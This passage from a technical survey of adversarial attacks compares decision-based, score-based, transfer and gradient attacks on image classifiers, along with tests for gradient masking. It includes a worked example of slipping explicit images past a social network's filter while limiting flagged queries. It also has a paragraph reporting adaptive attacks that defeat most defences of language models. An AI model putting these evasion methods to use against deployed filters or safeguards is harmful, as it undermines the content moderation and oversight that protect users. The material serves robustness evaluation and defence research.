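Boundary Attack throws away every step that ends on the correct side of the boundary, although a failed step also says something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both answers to estimate the direction in which the margin changes fastest. At a boundary point $x_t$, the attacker draws $B$ random unit vectors $u_b$ and queries the model at $x_t + \delta u_b$. Let $\phi_b$ be +1 if the model errs there and −1 if it is correct, and let $\bar\phi$ be the average answer. The estimated direction is

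$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \left(\phi_b - \bar\phi\right) u_b.$$

Directions that lead to errors count positively and the others negatively. Subtracting the average of these values reduces the noise when the starting point is slightly off the boundary and most directions give the same result.

In each round, the attacker moves the current image to the boundary by binary search, obtains $\hat v$ from the queries above, and then steps along $\hat v$ into the misclassified region. The step size in round $t$ starts at the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$ and is halved until the model misclassifies the new image. The next binary search runs from this image towards the original and usually reaches the boundary at a point closer to the original. For an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker steps along the signs of $\hat v$, as PGD does with the gradient.

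Losing the sizes of the changes costs surprisingly little. If the boundary is locally flat and the attacker is exactly on it, the cosine similarity between $\hat v$ and the true direction in $d$ dimensions is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (\pi d/2 - 1)/B}}.$$

The random-direction estimate from scores has the same form with $d$ in place of $\pi d/2$, so an attacker with only labels needs about 1.57 times as many directions for the same accuracy. But each direction takes only one label query, compared with two score queries for a central difference. On CIFAR-10, 200 queries give a cosine of 0.20 from labels and 0.18 from scores. The label-only attacker is at a disadvantage mainly because it can estimate the gradient only at the boundary, which it has to find again in every round.

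HopSkipJump also has to locate the decision boundary very precisely. Its probe length δ is the distance from the original image divided by the number of input dimensions $d$, or 1/3,072 of that distance on CIFAR-10. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost parallel to the boundary, so a probe moves only about 1/170,000 of the distance towards or away from it. If the starting point is much further from the boundary than that, nearly all probes return the same label. For ℓ2 attacks, the binary search therefore continues to one part in 170,000, which takes 18 queries instead of 10.

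The table shows the median perturbation on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, measured as the largest change to any colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. Opt is an earlier attack that searches over directions.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 33 | 5.9 |
| 5,000 | 27 | 24 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 4.8 | 19 | 1.3 |

HopSkipJump's first round uses 100 directions and later rounds use more, so 1,000 queries allow only about five rounds. Boundary Attack was designed for ℓ2 distance, which puts it at a disadvantage here, but HopSkipJump also did better in ℓ2. Its median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, compared with 2.78 for Boundary Attack and 2.07 for Opt.

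Targeted attacks on large images still require many queries. On ImageNet, the median ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted HopSkipJump and 10.95 for the targeted version. Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which uses gradients, reached 0.96.

### Searching over directions

Opt and its successors restore a continuous objective in another way. For a direction θ, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance from the original image to the boundary:

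$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : \text{the model errs at } x + \lambda\,\theta/\|\theta\|\right\}.$$

Although the label changes abruptly, $g$ usually changes smoothly with the direction, so the attacker can minimise it with finite differences. Opt computed each value of $g$ by binary search, so it needed around 20,000 queries per image.

*Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) needs only one query to tell whether a new direction is better. The attacker moves the current distance $g(\theta)$ in the new direction and checks the label. If the model misclassifies that point, the boundary is closer in that direction. Combining many such answers into a step cut the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 10.

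*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops gradient estimates and searches only directions in which every colour value moves up or down by the same amount. These directions point to the corners of the ℓ∞ budget, where PGD also tends to end. RayS starts with all values moving up, then reverses the direction of change for the whole image, for each half, for each quarter, and so on down to single values.

Suppose the best direction so far causes an error when each pixel value changes by 20. RayS reverses one block of that direction and queries the image at 20. If the label is still "cat", it discards the new direction. If the label is wrong, it runs a binary search between 0 and 20 to find the new, shorter distance. Most directions fail the first check, so RayS runs few binary searches. *ADBA* (2024) reduces the number of queries further by comparing two directions at an approximate boundary distance,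 chosen from the typical distribution of such distances.

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images with a median of 344 queries, and HopSkipJump on 99.7% with a median of 714. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, Chen and Gu report 99.8% for RayS and 19.9% for HopSkipJump, with up to 10,000 queries each. The HopSkipJump figure is hard to reconcile with the attack's original evaluation, where the median perturbation on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half the images should have fallen within 0.05. The two tests used different images, but a poorly running baseline more plausibly explains a gap this large.

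RayS also has the advantage of not using a loss such as cross-entropy or the margin. It ranks candidates by their distance to the decision boundary, so it avoids the errors caused by a loss that rewards the wrong changes. On the adversarial interpolation model, whose imbalanced gradients had defeated PGD, RayS reduced accuracy to 46.9% with up to 40,000 queries, compared with 75.3% for PGD and 69.0% for Square Attack in the same tests. The gradient-based Margin Decomposition attack later reduced accuracy to 45.1% by using a better loss, so the RayS result had exposed a problem with the loss that PGD used.

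### Queries of unequal cost

Some queries are riskier for an attacker than others, which a simple query count doesn't reflect. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's filter. Each image the filter recognises counts as a violation. The social network X allows 2,400 posts a day but suspends an account after about five to ten violations. In an ordinary boundary attack, the filter would recognise about half the images, so an account with a limit of ten violations would last for about 20 posts.

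Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues' earlier "stealthy" attacks minimised only the number of flagged queries. They replaced binary search with a search that approaches the boundary from the unflagged side in small steps. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump made around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. At the limits above, the flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, and the unflagged ones, which the attack did not try to minimise, would use up about 400.

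Salmani and colleagues minimise a weighted total of queries, counting each flagged query as $c$ and any other query as 1. Their search queries the point $1/(c+1)$ of the way into the interval from the unflagged end. With $c = 1$ this is the midpoint, as in ordinary binary search, and with a very large $c$ the method becomes the line search of the stealthy attacks.

Suppose a flagged query counts as much as $c = 10$ unflagged ones, and the attacker wants to locate the boundary to one part in 1,000. Binary search takes 10 queries, with 5 flagged on average, which is equivalent to 55 unflagged queries. The asymmetric search takes a little over 20 queries, but only about two are flagged, so its total is about 41. At $c = 1,000$, the total for binary search is roughly 2.5 times that of the asymmetric search.

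They also change HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary direction. The attacker moves the centre of the probes a short way into the unflagged region, so fewer of them cross the boundary, and gives the rarer flagged answers more weight. Together, these changes improved on earlier attacks by up to 40% in some settings. An evaluator who owns the model faces no penalty for flagged queries, so these improvements matter more for judging real threats than for measuring robust accuracy.

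### Saturation, random labels and irregular boundaries

Saturated probabilities do not affect label-only attacks, because multiplying every logit by 100 does not change which one is largest. Random logit scaling, Dashed Line and gradient confusion also leave the labels unchanged, so they give no protection against these attacks either.

Brendel and colleagues tested Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation. Its median perturbation was 8% longer on the distilled digit network than on the ordinary one, and 52% longer on the distilled CIFAR-10 network. They describe the sizes as fairly similar. Distillation changes a network's weights, so the decision boundary may really be somewhat further away on CIFAR-10, but it is still far too close for the defence to be useful. With perturbations limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, HopSkipJump fooled a distilled digit network on 86%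 of images after 1,000 queries and on 99% after 50,000.

Randomness is more of a problem, because the same image can get different labels on different queries near the boundary. Suppose the label is unpredictable within a band that covers 1% of the line between the two images. The first six or seven steps of a binary search are reliable, but the rest are close to coin flips, so they do not locate the boundary more precisely. Tiny probes inside the band hardly change the odds of either label, so the attacker needs longer probes or many more of them.

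Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on region-based classification, which classifies random points around the input and takes a majority vote. The attack was unstable until they stopped its binary search at 1% precision. It then fooled the defence on 82% of digits within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 after 2,000 queries, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it performed about as well as BPDA. They conclude that stochastic gradients do not stop the attack. But away from the decision boundary, a majority vote removes most of the randomness, so this was a fairly mild test.

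A chance misclassification can also mislead Boundary Attack, as it does Square Attack. Boundary Attack may accept an image that the model usually classifies correctly and continue from it, so the final distance makes the attack look more effective than it is.

An irregular boundary causes different errors, because a line from the original image may cross it several times. If the model misclassifies images at distances between 6 and 7 and again beyond 30, a binary search that starts at a distance of 40 will next test 20, where the model is correct, and end at 30. With a distance budget of 8, the attacker would count this direction as a failure and miss the misclassification at 6. Cheng and colleagues note that binary search is valid only in a small region, and that the general case needs a fine-grained search first.

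Boundaries made of many small steps also slow the attack down. Chen and colleagues tested a random forest, which has no gradient, on digits whose pixels had been turned black or white at a brightness cut-off. With the cut-off at 0.5, HopSkipJump needed 3,000 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distance of 3, and Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000 queries. With the cut-off at 0.1, a small change turns a dark pixel white, and HopSkipJump fooled the forest within a distance of 3 on about 96% of digits after 1,000 queries. The cut-off affected the forest's robustness far more than the lack of gradients did.

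### Training a substitute from labels

Labels are also enough to train a substitute model, which gives the attacker exact gradients again, though of a different network. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 to 150 images and asked the target to label them. They trained a small network on the answers, then used it to choose new images to query. Each new image is an old one with every pixel moved up or down by λ, according to the sign of the derivative of the substitute's output for the assigned label:

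$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x F_{\tilde y}(x)\right).$$

Here $F_{\tilde y}$ is the substitute's output for the label $\tilde y$ that the target gave. The attacker makes each new image by moving an existing one in a direction that changes the substitute's output quickly, so the target's labels for the new images help the substitute copy the target's boundary. Random noise did not work as a source of new images. The training set doubles each round, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The attacker then runs FGSM on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target.

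The first target was a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind. The substitute classified 81.2% of digits correctly, compared with the target's 95%, yet its adversarial examples fooled the target 84.24% of the time at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. When the researchers drew the starting digits themselves on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy was 67.0%, but the attack still succeeded 78.72% of the time. A substitute evidently doesn't need to be a good classifier for its adversarial examples to fool the target.

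Attacks using a logistic-regression substitute trained on 800 queries caused a model hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96.19% of digits and one hosted by Google to misclassify 88.94%. About 8% of these would have been errors without any attack. The attacker makes the 800 queries only once and can then perturb any number of digits, whereas HopSkipJump needs new queries for each image. But digits are an easy case, and Brendel and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that nobody had shown the method to work on more varied images, such as those in CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

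Papernot and colleagues say that the substitute's design has limited influence on the result, but their figures are less clear. The attack's success rate at ε = 0.4 ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine designs. It was highest when the substitute had the same design as the target, and removing all the convolutional layers lowered it the most.

### Transfer as a test of masking

The same team used substitutes to test two defences. The table shows how often FGSM fooled a digit-recognition network adversarially trained on FGSM examples, with the attack computed either on the network itself or on a substitute.

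| ε in training | ε in the attack | Network's own gradients | Substitute's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

At both attack budgets, the network trained at 0.15 shows the gradient masking described in the first section. For the network trained at 0.3 and attacked at 0.4, the gradient-based attack was stronger than the black-box one. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training against small perturbations masks gradients, while training against larger ones prevents the black-box attack. The second conclusion is based on FGSM, a single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM at large ε had no robustness to PGD, so the 0.91% and 1.31% probably reflect the weakness of FGSM more than the robustness of the network.

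Transfer attacks also succeeded against all three of their distilled networks, trained at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The substitute is trained only on predicted labels, which do not depend on the scale of the logits, so it learns the decision boundary without the saturation.

A model that resists a transferred attack, however, may still be easy to fool. The designers of the guided denoiser, the ImageNet defence, trained it to make the classifier respond to the cleaned image as it would to the unperturbed one. Its accuracy was 75% under transferred examples but fell to 0% when Uesato and colleagues tested it. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network with no masked gradients, so an attacker who has it can reach 0% by running PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. The transferred perturbations were aimed at models without the denoiser, and the denoiser had learned to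 remove perturbations of that kind.

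## How the attacks compare in strength and cost

PGD did far better than transfer against the guided denoiser, but the transferred examples came from a different model, so the gap doesn't measure how much access to gradients helps an attack. Measuring that requires comparing attacks with the same model, norm, perturbation budget and loss, and counting the computation or queries each attack uses.

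### The same attack with exact and estimated gradients

Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017) came close to such a controlled comparison in *Exploring the Space of Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced the gradient in FGSM and its multi-step version with coordinate-by-coordinate finite differences and left the rest of each attack unchanged. With the logit margin as the loss, the one-step estimated-gradient attack on a 32-layer CIFAR-10 ResNet succeeded almost exactly as often as FGSM with the true gradient. At ε = 8, the ten-step estimated-gradient attack fooled all three undefended CIFAR-10 networks on 100% of images. Estimating the gradient required extra queries but did not weaken the attacks on these networks.

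The choice of loss made a much larger difference. The table shows success rates for the ten-step attack with estimated gradients.

| CIFAR-10 network | Cross-entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 62% | 100% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 46% | 100% |
| Small convolutional network | 66% | 100% |

Changing one pixel often left the true class's probability exactly the same, so Bhagoji and colleagues needed a probe size of 1 for cross-entropy, compared with 0.01 for the margin. Pixel values in the digit images run from 0 to 1, so a probe of 1 spans the whole range. Running PGD on the margin and a black-box attack on cross-entropy would therefore give PGD an advantage that came from the loss, not from access to the gradient.

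The length of the attack matters too, as the conflicting rankings of surrogate gradients for spiking networks showed.

### The cost of a gradient

Backpropagation is cheap because its cost doesn't grow with the number of derivatives in the way that finite differences do. Suppose a layer multiplies $n$ inputs by a matrix $W$ to produce $m$ outputs. The forward pass takes $mn$ multiplications. On the backward pass, the layer receives the derivatives of the loss with respect to its $m$ outputs, collected in a vector $r$, and computes

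$$\nabla_{\text{input}} L = W^{\top} r,$$

which takes another $mn$ multiplications. Training also needs the derivatives with respect to the weights, at a cost of $mn$ more, but an attacker can skip those. One gradient therefore costs about as much as two forward passes, or three if the software computes the weight derivatives anyway.

Ten steps of PGD take as much computation as 20 to 30 forward passes. Estimating the gradient one coordinate at a time for ten steps on CIFAR-10 takes $10 \times 2 \times 3{,}072 = 61{,}440$ queries, each a forward pass, which is at least 2,000 times as many. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the estimates would take about three million queries, while PGD would still need only the equivalent of 20 to 30. Backpropagation uses more memory, which became a problem for diffusion-based purifiers but rarely is for an ordinary classifier.

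Bhagoji and colleagues cut the number of queries by changing eight randomly chosen pixels together and using one estimated derivative for all eight. The table compares their attack with other black-box attacks on an undefended digit classifier at ε = 0.3. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of candidate images towards the best ones found so far.

| Attack | Queries per image | Success rate | Seconds per image |
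|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, one step | 1,568 | 92.9% | 0.09 |
| Finite differences, 40 steps | 62,720 | 100% | 3.5 |
| Groups of eight pixels, many steps | 8,000 | 98.4% | 0.43 |
| SPSA | 8,000 | 96.7% | 1.25 |
| Particle swarm | 10,000 | 84.1% | 21.2 |

Grouping loses most of the detail in the gradient. If neighbouring derivatives were unrelated, the cosine similarity between the grouped estimate and the true gradient would be about $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.35. Using the same number of queries on random sign vectors gives 0.33, so the two methods should perform about equally well. Bhagoji and colleagues ran SPSA with a single random direction per step and found it very sensitive to the step size and probe size, which may explain why SPSA's success rate was slightly lower.

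They also estimated the gradient along the main patterns of variation in a set of similar images (their principal components). With 400 components, the one-step attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 ResNet fell from 86.0% to 66.9%. Repeated steps made up for most of the loss from this cruder estimate, and the many-step attack fooled the model on 98% of images with about 8,000 queries.

Larger images need more queries. Uesato and colleagues reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network to less than 5% accuracy with 2,048 model evaluations per image. On ImageNet, they varied the number of estimates per step and ran each attack for up to 300 steps at ε = 2. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 under these attacks. The cosine comes from the formula for random sign vectors and assumes images 224 pixels wide.

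| Estimates per step | Cosine for SPSA | Accuracy under SPSA | Accuracy under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.04 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 0.06 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 0.12 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0.23 | 0% | 10% |

NES stayed within one percentage point of SPSA throughout. ZOO probably did worse because it changes only the coordinates it has just probed. At 256 coordinates per step, 300 steps can reach at most about half of the 150,528 coordinates. The test also left out the shortcuts ZOO's designers added for ImageNet. Even so, the 43-point gap between two score-based attacks shows that a poor result for one black-box attack is weak evidence about the others.

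At 8,192 estimates per step, SPSA could use almost five million queries on a single image if the attack kept failing. An evaluator can run these in large batches on a graphics processor, but someone attacking a commercial service would have to pay for each one.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target if the attacker already has a suitable substitute. Examples computed on the wide ResNet fooled ResNet-32 on 99% of images but fooled the small convolutional network on only 34%. The attack using estimated gradients reached 100% on both. In these tests, transfer was nearly as strong as a gradient-based attack when the substitute resembled the target, but much weaker otherwise.

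### Adversarially trained networks

Undefended networks are so easy to fool that testing on them does little to distinguish one strong attack from another. Adversarially trained networks are a better test because they resist most attacks on many images, and those trained with PGD usually show little sign of gradient masking.

Uesato and colleagues ran PGD and SPSA on such a network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Both attacks minimised the logit margin and had up to 100 steps. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on two of the 1,000 images tested (0.2%). It follows that PGD succeeded where SPSA failed on about 4.2% of images, and that running both attacks would lower accuracy only from 47% to 46.8%.

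A lack of queries doesn't explain SPSA's four-point disadvantage very well. At each step, SPSA took the mean of 8,192 gradient estimates, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true gradient on CIFAR-10, and it could use up to 1.6 million queries per image. Better estimates might have closed part of the gap, but there is no sign that measuring the loss over finite distances found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

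*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported a similar result for a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with extra unlabelled images. Accuracy was 61.1% under PGD and 64.9% under 40 steps of SPSA, again with 8,192 estimates per step. The two attacks usually reached similar final margins, and SPSA rarely did better.

PGD and SPSA can give similar results and still both miss adversarial examples. They minimised the same untargeted margin, so they may miss the same ones. AutoAttack also targets the wrong classes one at a time. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, lists a network from the same paper at about 56% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than under PGD or SPSA, though this may not be exactly the network tested with SPSA.

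AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one random search, Square Attack, so the two kinds can be compared on the same images. Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation included a CIFAR-10 network by Yair Carmon and colleagues, trained with extra unlabelled images. Its accuracy was about 62% under APGD with cross-entropy, 59.5% under targeted APGD with the DLR loss, and 60% under FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest point on the decision boundary. Under Square Attack it was about 67%. All four attacks together also left 59.5%, so the other three found almost nothing that targeted APGD had missed.

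Square Attack's small contribution on the RobustBench leaderboard can't be taken as typical of newly proposed defences, because the leaderboard's rules exclude many of the defences on which a black-box attack would do best. RobustBench generally accepts only models that are deterministic, have nonzero gradients and run no optimisation loop while classifying.

Bhagoji and colleagues compared gradient-estimation attacks with transfer attacks on three adversarially trained versions of their CIFAR-10 ResNet. The table shows error rates at ε = 8, including mistakes the network makes without an attack.

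| Training examples | No attack | Best transfer attack | Estimated gradient, one step | Estimated gradient, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.9% | 30.2% | 8.5% | 100% |
| FGSM, some from other networks | 8.3% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 100% |
| Ten-step attack | 20.9% | 23.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

Only the network trained on ten-step examples was substantially robust. Compared with its error rate on clean images, the best transfer attack raised its errors by about two percentage points, and random noise raised them by half a point. Tested with transfer attacks alone, this network would have seemed almost perfectly robust.

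On the network trained on FGSM examples, the one-step attack with estimated gradients failed much as FGSM did. It estimated the gradient by changing pixel values by only 0.01 on the 0-to-255 scale, so it measured nearly the same misleading gradient that FGSM used. Ten steps were enough to overcome the problem.

The same happened on a digit classifier trained on FGSM examples. The one-step estimated attack succeeded on 2.8% of images, and adding a random first step raised this to 32.2%. The best transfer attack reached 16.5%. It is therefore more useful to know how far apart an attack's queries are and where it starts than whether it is "black-box".

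### Kernel machines

Kernel machines classify an input by comparing it with the training examples. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* writes the outputs as

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i K(x, x_i),$$

where $K$ measures the similarity between the input and training example $x_i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are learned. The paper reports that these models are more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points on some image-classification tasks. Gradient masking could have produced such a result, so the comparison with SPSA matters.

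SPSA beat PGD on only one type of model, the Laplace random-feature classifier. This classifier approximates a kernel machine that uses the Laplace kernel, whose similarity score falls exponentially with distance. The exact Laplace kernel machines showed no gradient masking, so the masking seems to come from the approximation.

The random features plausibly explain this. The approximation replaces the kernel with a weighted sum of waves such as $\cos(w \cdot x + b)$, with each $w$ drawn at random. For the Laplace kernel, the distribution of $w$ has heavy tails, so a few waves oscillate extremely fast. A wave with a $w$ 100 times as large has the same height but a slope up to 100 times as steep. Such a wave can dominate the gradient while hardly affecting how the model's output changes over a longer distance. SPSA averages over much of this fast oscillation if its probe is long enough.

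SPSA did better than PGD on the Laplace random-feature classifier even though its gradient estimates were poor. It used 16 random directions per estimate, which on a 784-pixel image gives a cosine of only about 0.14 with the gradient of a smooth loss. An attack this weak would normally do much worse than PGD, so its success is a strong sign that this classifier masks its gradients. Its failure on the other models is weaker evidence against masking, because 16 samples may have been too few.

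### Logit pairing

Logit pairing is a family of training methods that Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow proposed in 2018. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired training images. Logit squeezing penalises large logits directly. Both require much less computation than PGD training because they use noisy images instead of adversarial examples.

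Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked digit classifiers trained with these two methods. With the same budget, ordinary PGD left each classifier correct on more than half of the images, while Square Attack, a black-box attack, left each correct on fewer than one in ten.

The penalties distort the loss surface around the training images, creating local maxima where PGD gets stuck. Square Attack makes large changes, which take it past many of these maxima. Small logits alone would not explain PGD's failure, since their scale doesn't affect a sign-based attack on the margin. Marius Mosbach and colleagues had already shown in 2018, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, that PGD did far better with suitable settings and many random restarts. Square Attack's advantage was therefore over a standard version of PGD, and the gradients were still useful from better starting points.

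### Substitutes trained on the defence's labels

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) argues that robustness to white-box attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to black-box ones. This is true of particular algorithms, since a defense can withstand a given white-box algorithm and still fail against a black-box one. It isn't true of attackers, because an attacker with white-box access can also run any black-box attack.

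Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences, each with a substitute network trained on labels from that defence. The attacker starts with some of the original training images and adds new ones using Papernot and colleagues' method. If the attacker starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the final round of training uses 400,000 labelled images, which is a large number, but the attacker only has to train the substitute once.

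On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 points over an undefended network, whichever of six methods the attacker used to compute adversarial examples on the substitute. The most revealing case is k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can alter which activations are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient becomes unreliable for finding adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy under the attack that was strongest against the undefended network, a many-step gradient attack with momentum.

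| Share of training images the attacker has | Undefended network | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA's discontinuities gave no protection because the attacker took gradients from an ordinary substitute model. Mahmood and colleagues describe k-WTA as about as robust as the undefended network or slightly worse, and attribute the difference to its lower clean accuracy. But clean accuracy differed by only about 5 points, too little to explain the gaps of 24 to 26 points in the middle rows.

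The table also shows how much a transfer attack depends on data. Even the undefended network looked fairly robust when the attacker had only 1% of the training images. Using labels from the target also strengthened the attack. An attacker with every training image and the original labels left the undefended network at 38.4%, compared with 25.9% for an attacker who queried the network for labels.

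The two defences with larger gains, Buffer Zones and The Odds Are Odd, can both reject suspicious inputs. Rejecting an adversarial example counts as a success for the defence, and rejected images are missing from the substitute's training set. Buffer Zones reached 92.6% in the strongest test, but its accuracy on clean images fell by 17 points. The Odds Are Odd reached 57.8% and lost 21 points of clean accuracy.

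Mahmood and colleagues give good evidence that gradient masking doesn't stop attacks transferred from a well-trained substitute model. They ran no white-box attacks of their own, however, so their results don't show that transfer attacks are stronger than gradient-based ones on any of these defences. Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and others had already broken k-WTA in 2020 using PGD with more steps and averaged gradients.

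### Changing only a few pixels

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels an attacker may change and usually lets those pixels take any colour. This makes gradients less useful even on an ordinary network. The attacker has to choose a set of pixels, and a 32-by-32 image has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets of ten. The gradient ranks individual pixels by the effect of a tiny change, but the attack can change the colour values of the chosen pixels by up to 255.

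Suppose brightening one pixel raises the loss by 0.02 per unit but has no further effect after 10 units. For another pixel, the rate starts at 0.001 per unit and grows, so that turning the pixel white adds 0.9. Ranking the pixels by gradient puts the first one ahead, although brightening it can add only 0.2. The effect of changing one pixel can also depend on changes to others, so the best pair may not include the best single pixel.

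Random search avoids this extrapolation by testing complete changes. Sparse-RS, which Croce, Andriushchenko and others introduced in 2020, keeps a set of altered pixels, replaces some of them at random and accepts the result if the loss improves. They reported that its untargeted ℓ0 version outperformed every black-box and white-box attack they compared it with on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The result reflects the gradient methods available at the time as well as the difficulty of the problem. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2024) chooses pixels and their colours separately, using gradients for both. Its designers combine it with a black-box attack for a more reliable evaluation. The attack on event-camera networks described earlier also combined gradients with direct tests of each change.

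### Discrete text

The same problem is worse for text. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, and backpropagation gives the gradient with respect to those numbers. The gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but an attacker has to replace the whole token with another from a fixed vocabulary. A linear prediction is often wrong for a change that large, so even attackers who use gradients have to check the predictions by running the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and others tested 12 defences for language models with gradient-based methods, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the team considered gradient-based methods less reliable for text than methods that search over the text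 itself. White-box access still helps in principle, but PGD's advantage on images doesn't automatically extend to text.

### Which attack suits which conditions

The table assumes that the attacker has the weights unless it says otherwise.

| Condition | Attack favoured | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model with useful gradients | PGD or APGD, with several losses | Each backward pass gives every derivative |
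| Saturated probabilities | Gradient-based, using the logits | The logits still respond to the input |
| Rounding or another step function with a good smooth stand-in | BPDA | The stand-in restores a useful direction at low cost |
| Step functions without a good stand-in | Score-based with large changes, or decision-based | Finite changes can cross the steps |
| Irregular loss close to the image | PGD with random restarts, or Square Attack | Both can avoid the misleading region |
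| Randomised model | PGD with EOT | One lucky score can mislead a random search |
| Scores altered but labels unchanged | Gradient-based on the original logits; without the weights, decision-based or transfer | The decision boundary has not moved |
| No weights and few queries | Transfer from a similar model | The attacker can compute the perturbation in advance |
| No weights, but scores and many queries | Score-based | The attacker can test changes on the target itself |
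| Only a few pixels may change | Random search combined with gradients | Large changes to a few pixels defeat linear predictions |
| Text | Search over complete replacements, sometimes guided by gradients | The attacker can't make an infinitesimal change |

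## Tests for gradient masking

The right attack depends on why a model's gradients fail, which an evaluator often doesn't know in advance. Some tests look for suspicious patterns in the results of ordinary attacks, and others check whether an attack can find adversarial examples at all.

### The five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each is a result that a properly working attack should not produce.

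1. A one-step attack does better than a many-step one. The many-step attack can take the same first step and then improve on it, so it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. Poor settings can also cause this result. Five steps of size 1 can't reach the edge of a budget of 8, while FGSM gets there at once.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box one. An attacker with the weights has all the black-box attacker's options and the gradients as well.
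3. An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, so accuracy should fall to 0%.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
5. A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate. Every perturbation allowed at ε = 8 is also allowed at ε = 16.

The fourth sign is informative because random sampling is such a weak attack. Suppose the loss is linear near a CIFAR-10 image and all 3,072 derivatives have the same size $s$. A full step along their signs raises the loss by $3072\,\varepsilon s$. If the attacker instead shifts each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, the change in the loss has a standard deviation of

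$$\varepsilon s \sqrt{3072/3} = 32\,\varepsilon s.$$

The best of 100,000 random points has a loss about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, so it raises the loss by about $141\,\varepsilon s$, less than 5% of what the gradient step achieves. Random sampling should therefore outperform the gradient step only if the gradient is a very poor indicator of how to raise the loss.

### What a black-box result proves

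Let $A_g$ be a model's accuracy under a gradient attack, $A_b$ its accuracy under a black-box attack on the same images, and $A^*$ its true robust accuracy. All that follows from the two measurements is

$$A^* \le \min(A_g, A_b).$$

If $A_b < A_g$, the gradient attack missed adversarial examples for at least a fraction $A_g - A_b$ of the images. The cause may be gradient masking, but it may also be an unsuitable loss or too few steps. If $A_b > A_g$, the black-box attack was weaker, and $A^*$ may still be far below both.

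*Measuring the False Sense of Security* attacked 25 CIFAR-10 networks, and the table shows five of them as examples. The budget is 8/255 unless the heading gives another.

| Training | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, unlimited | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples, 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 8.0% | 0% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM examples, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
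| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 67.5% | 61.5% | 0% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

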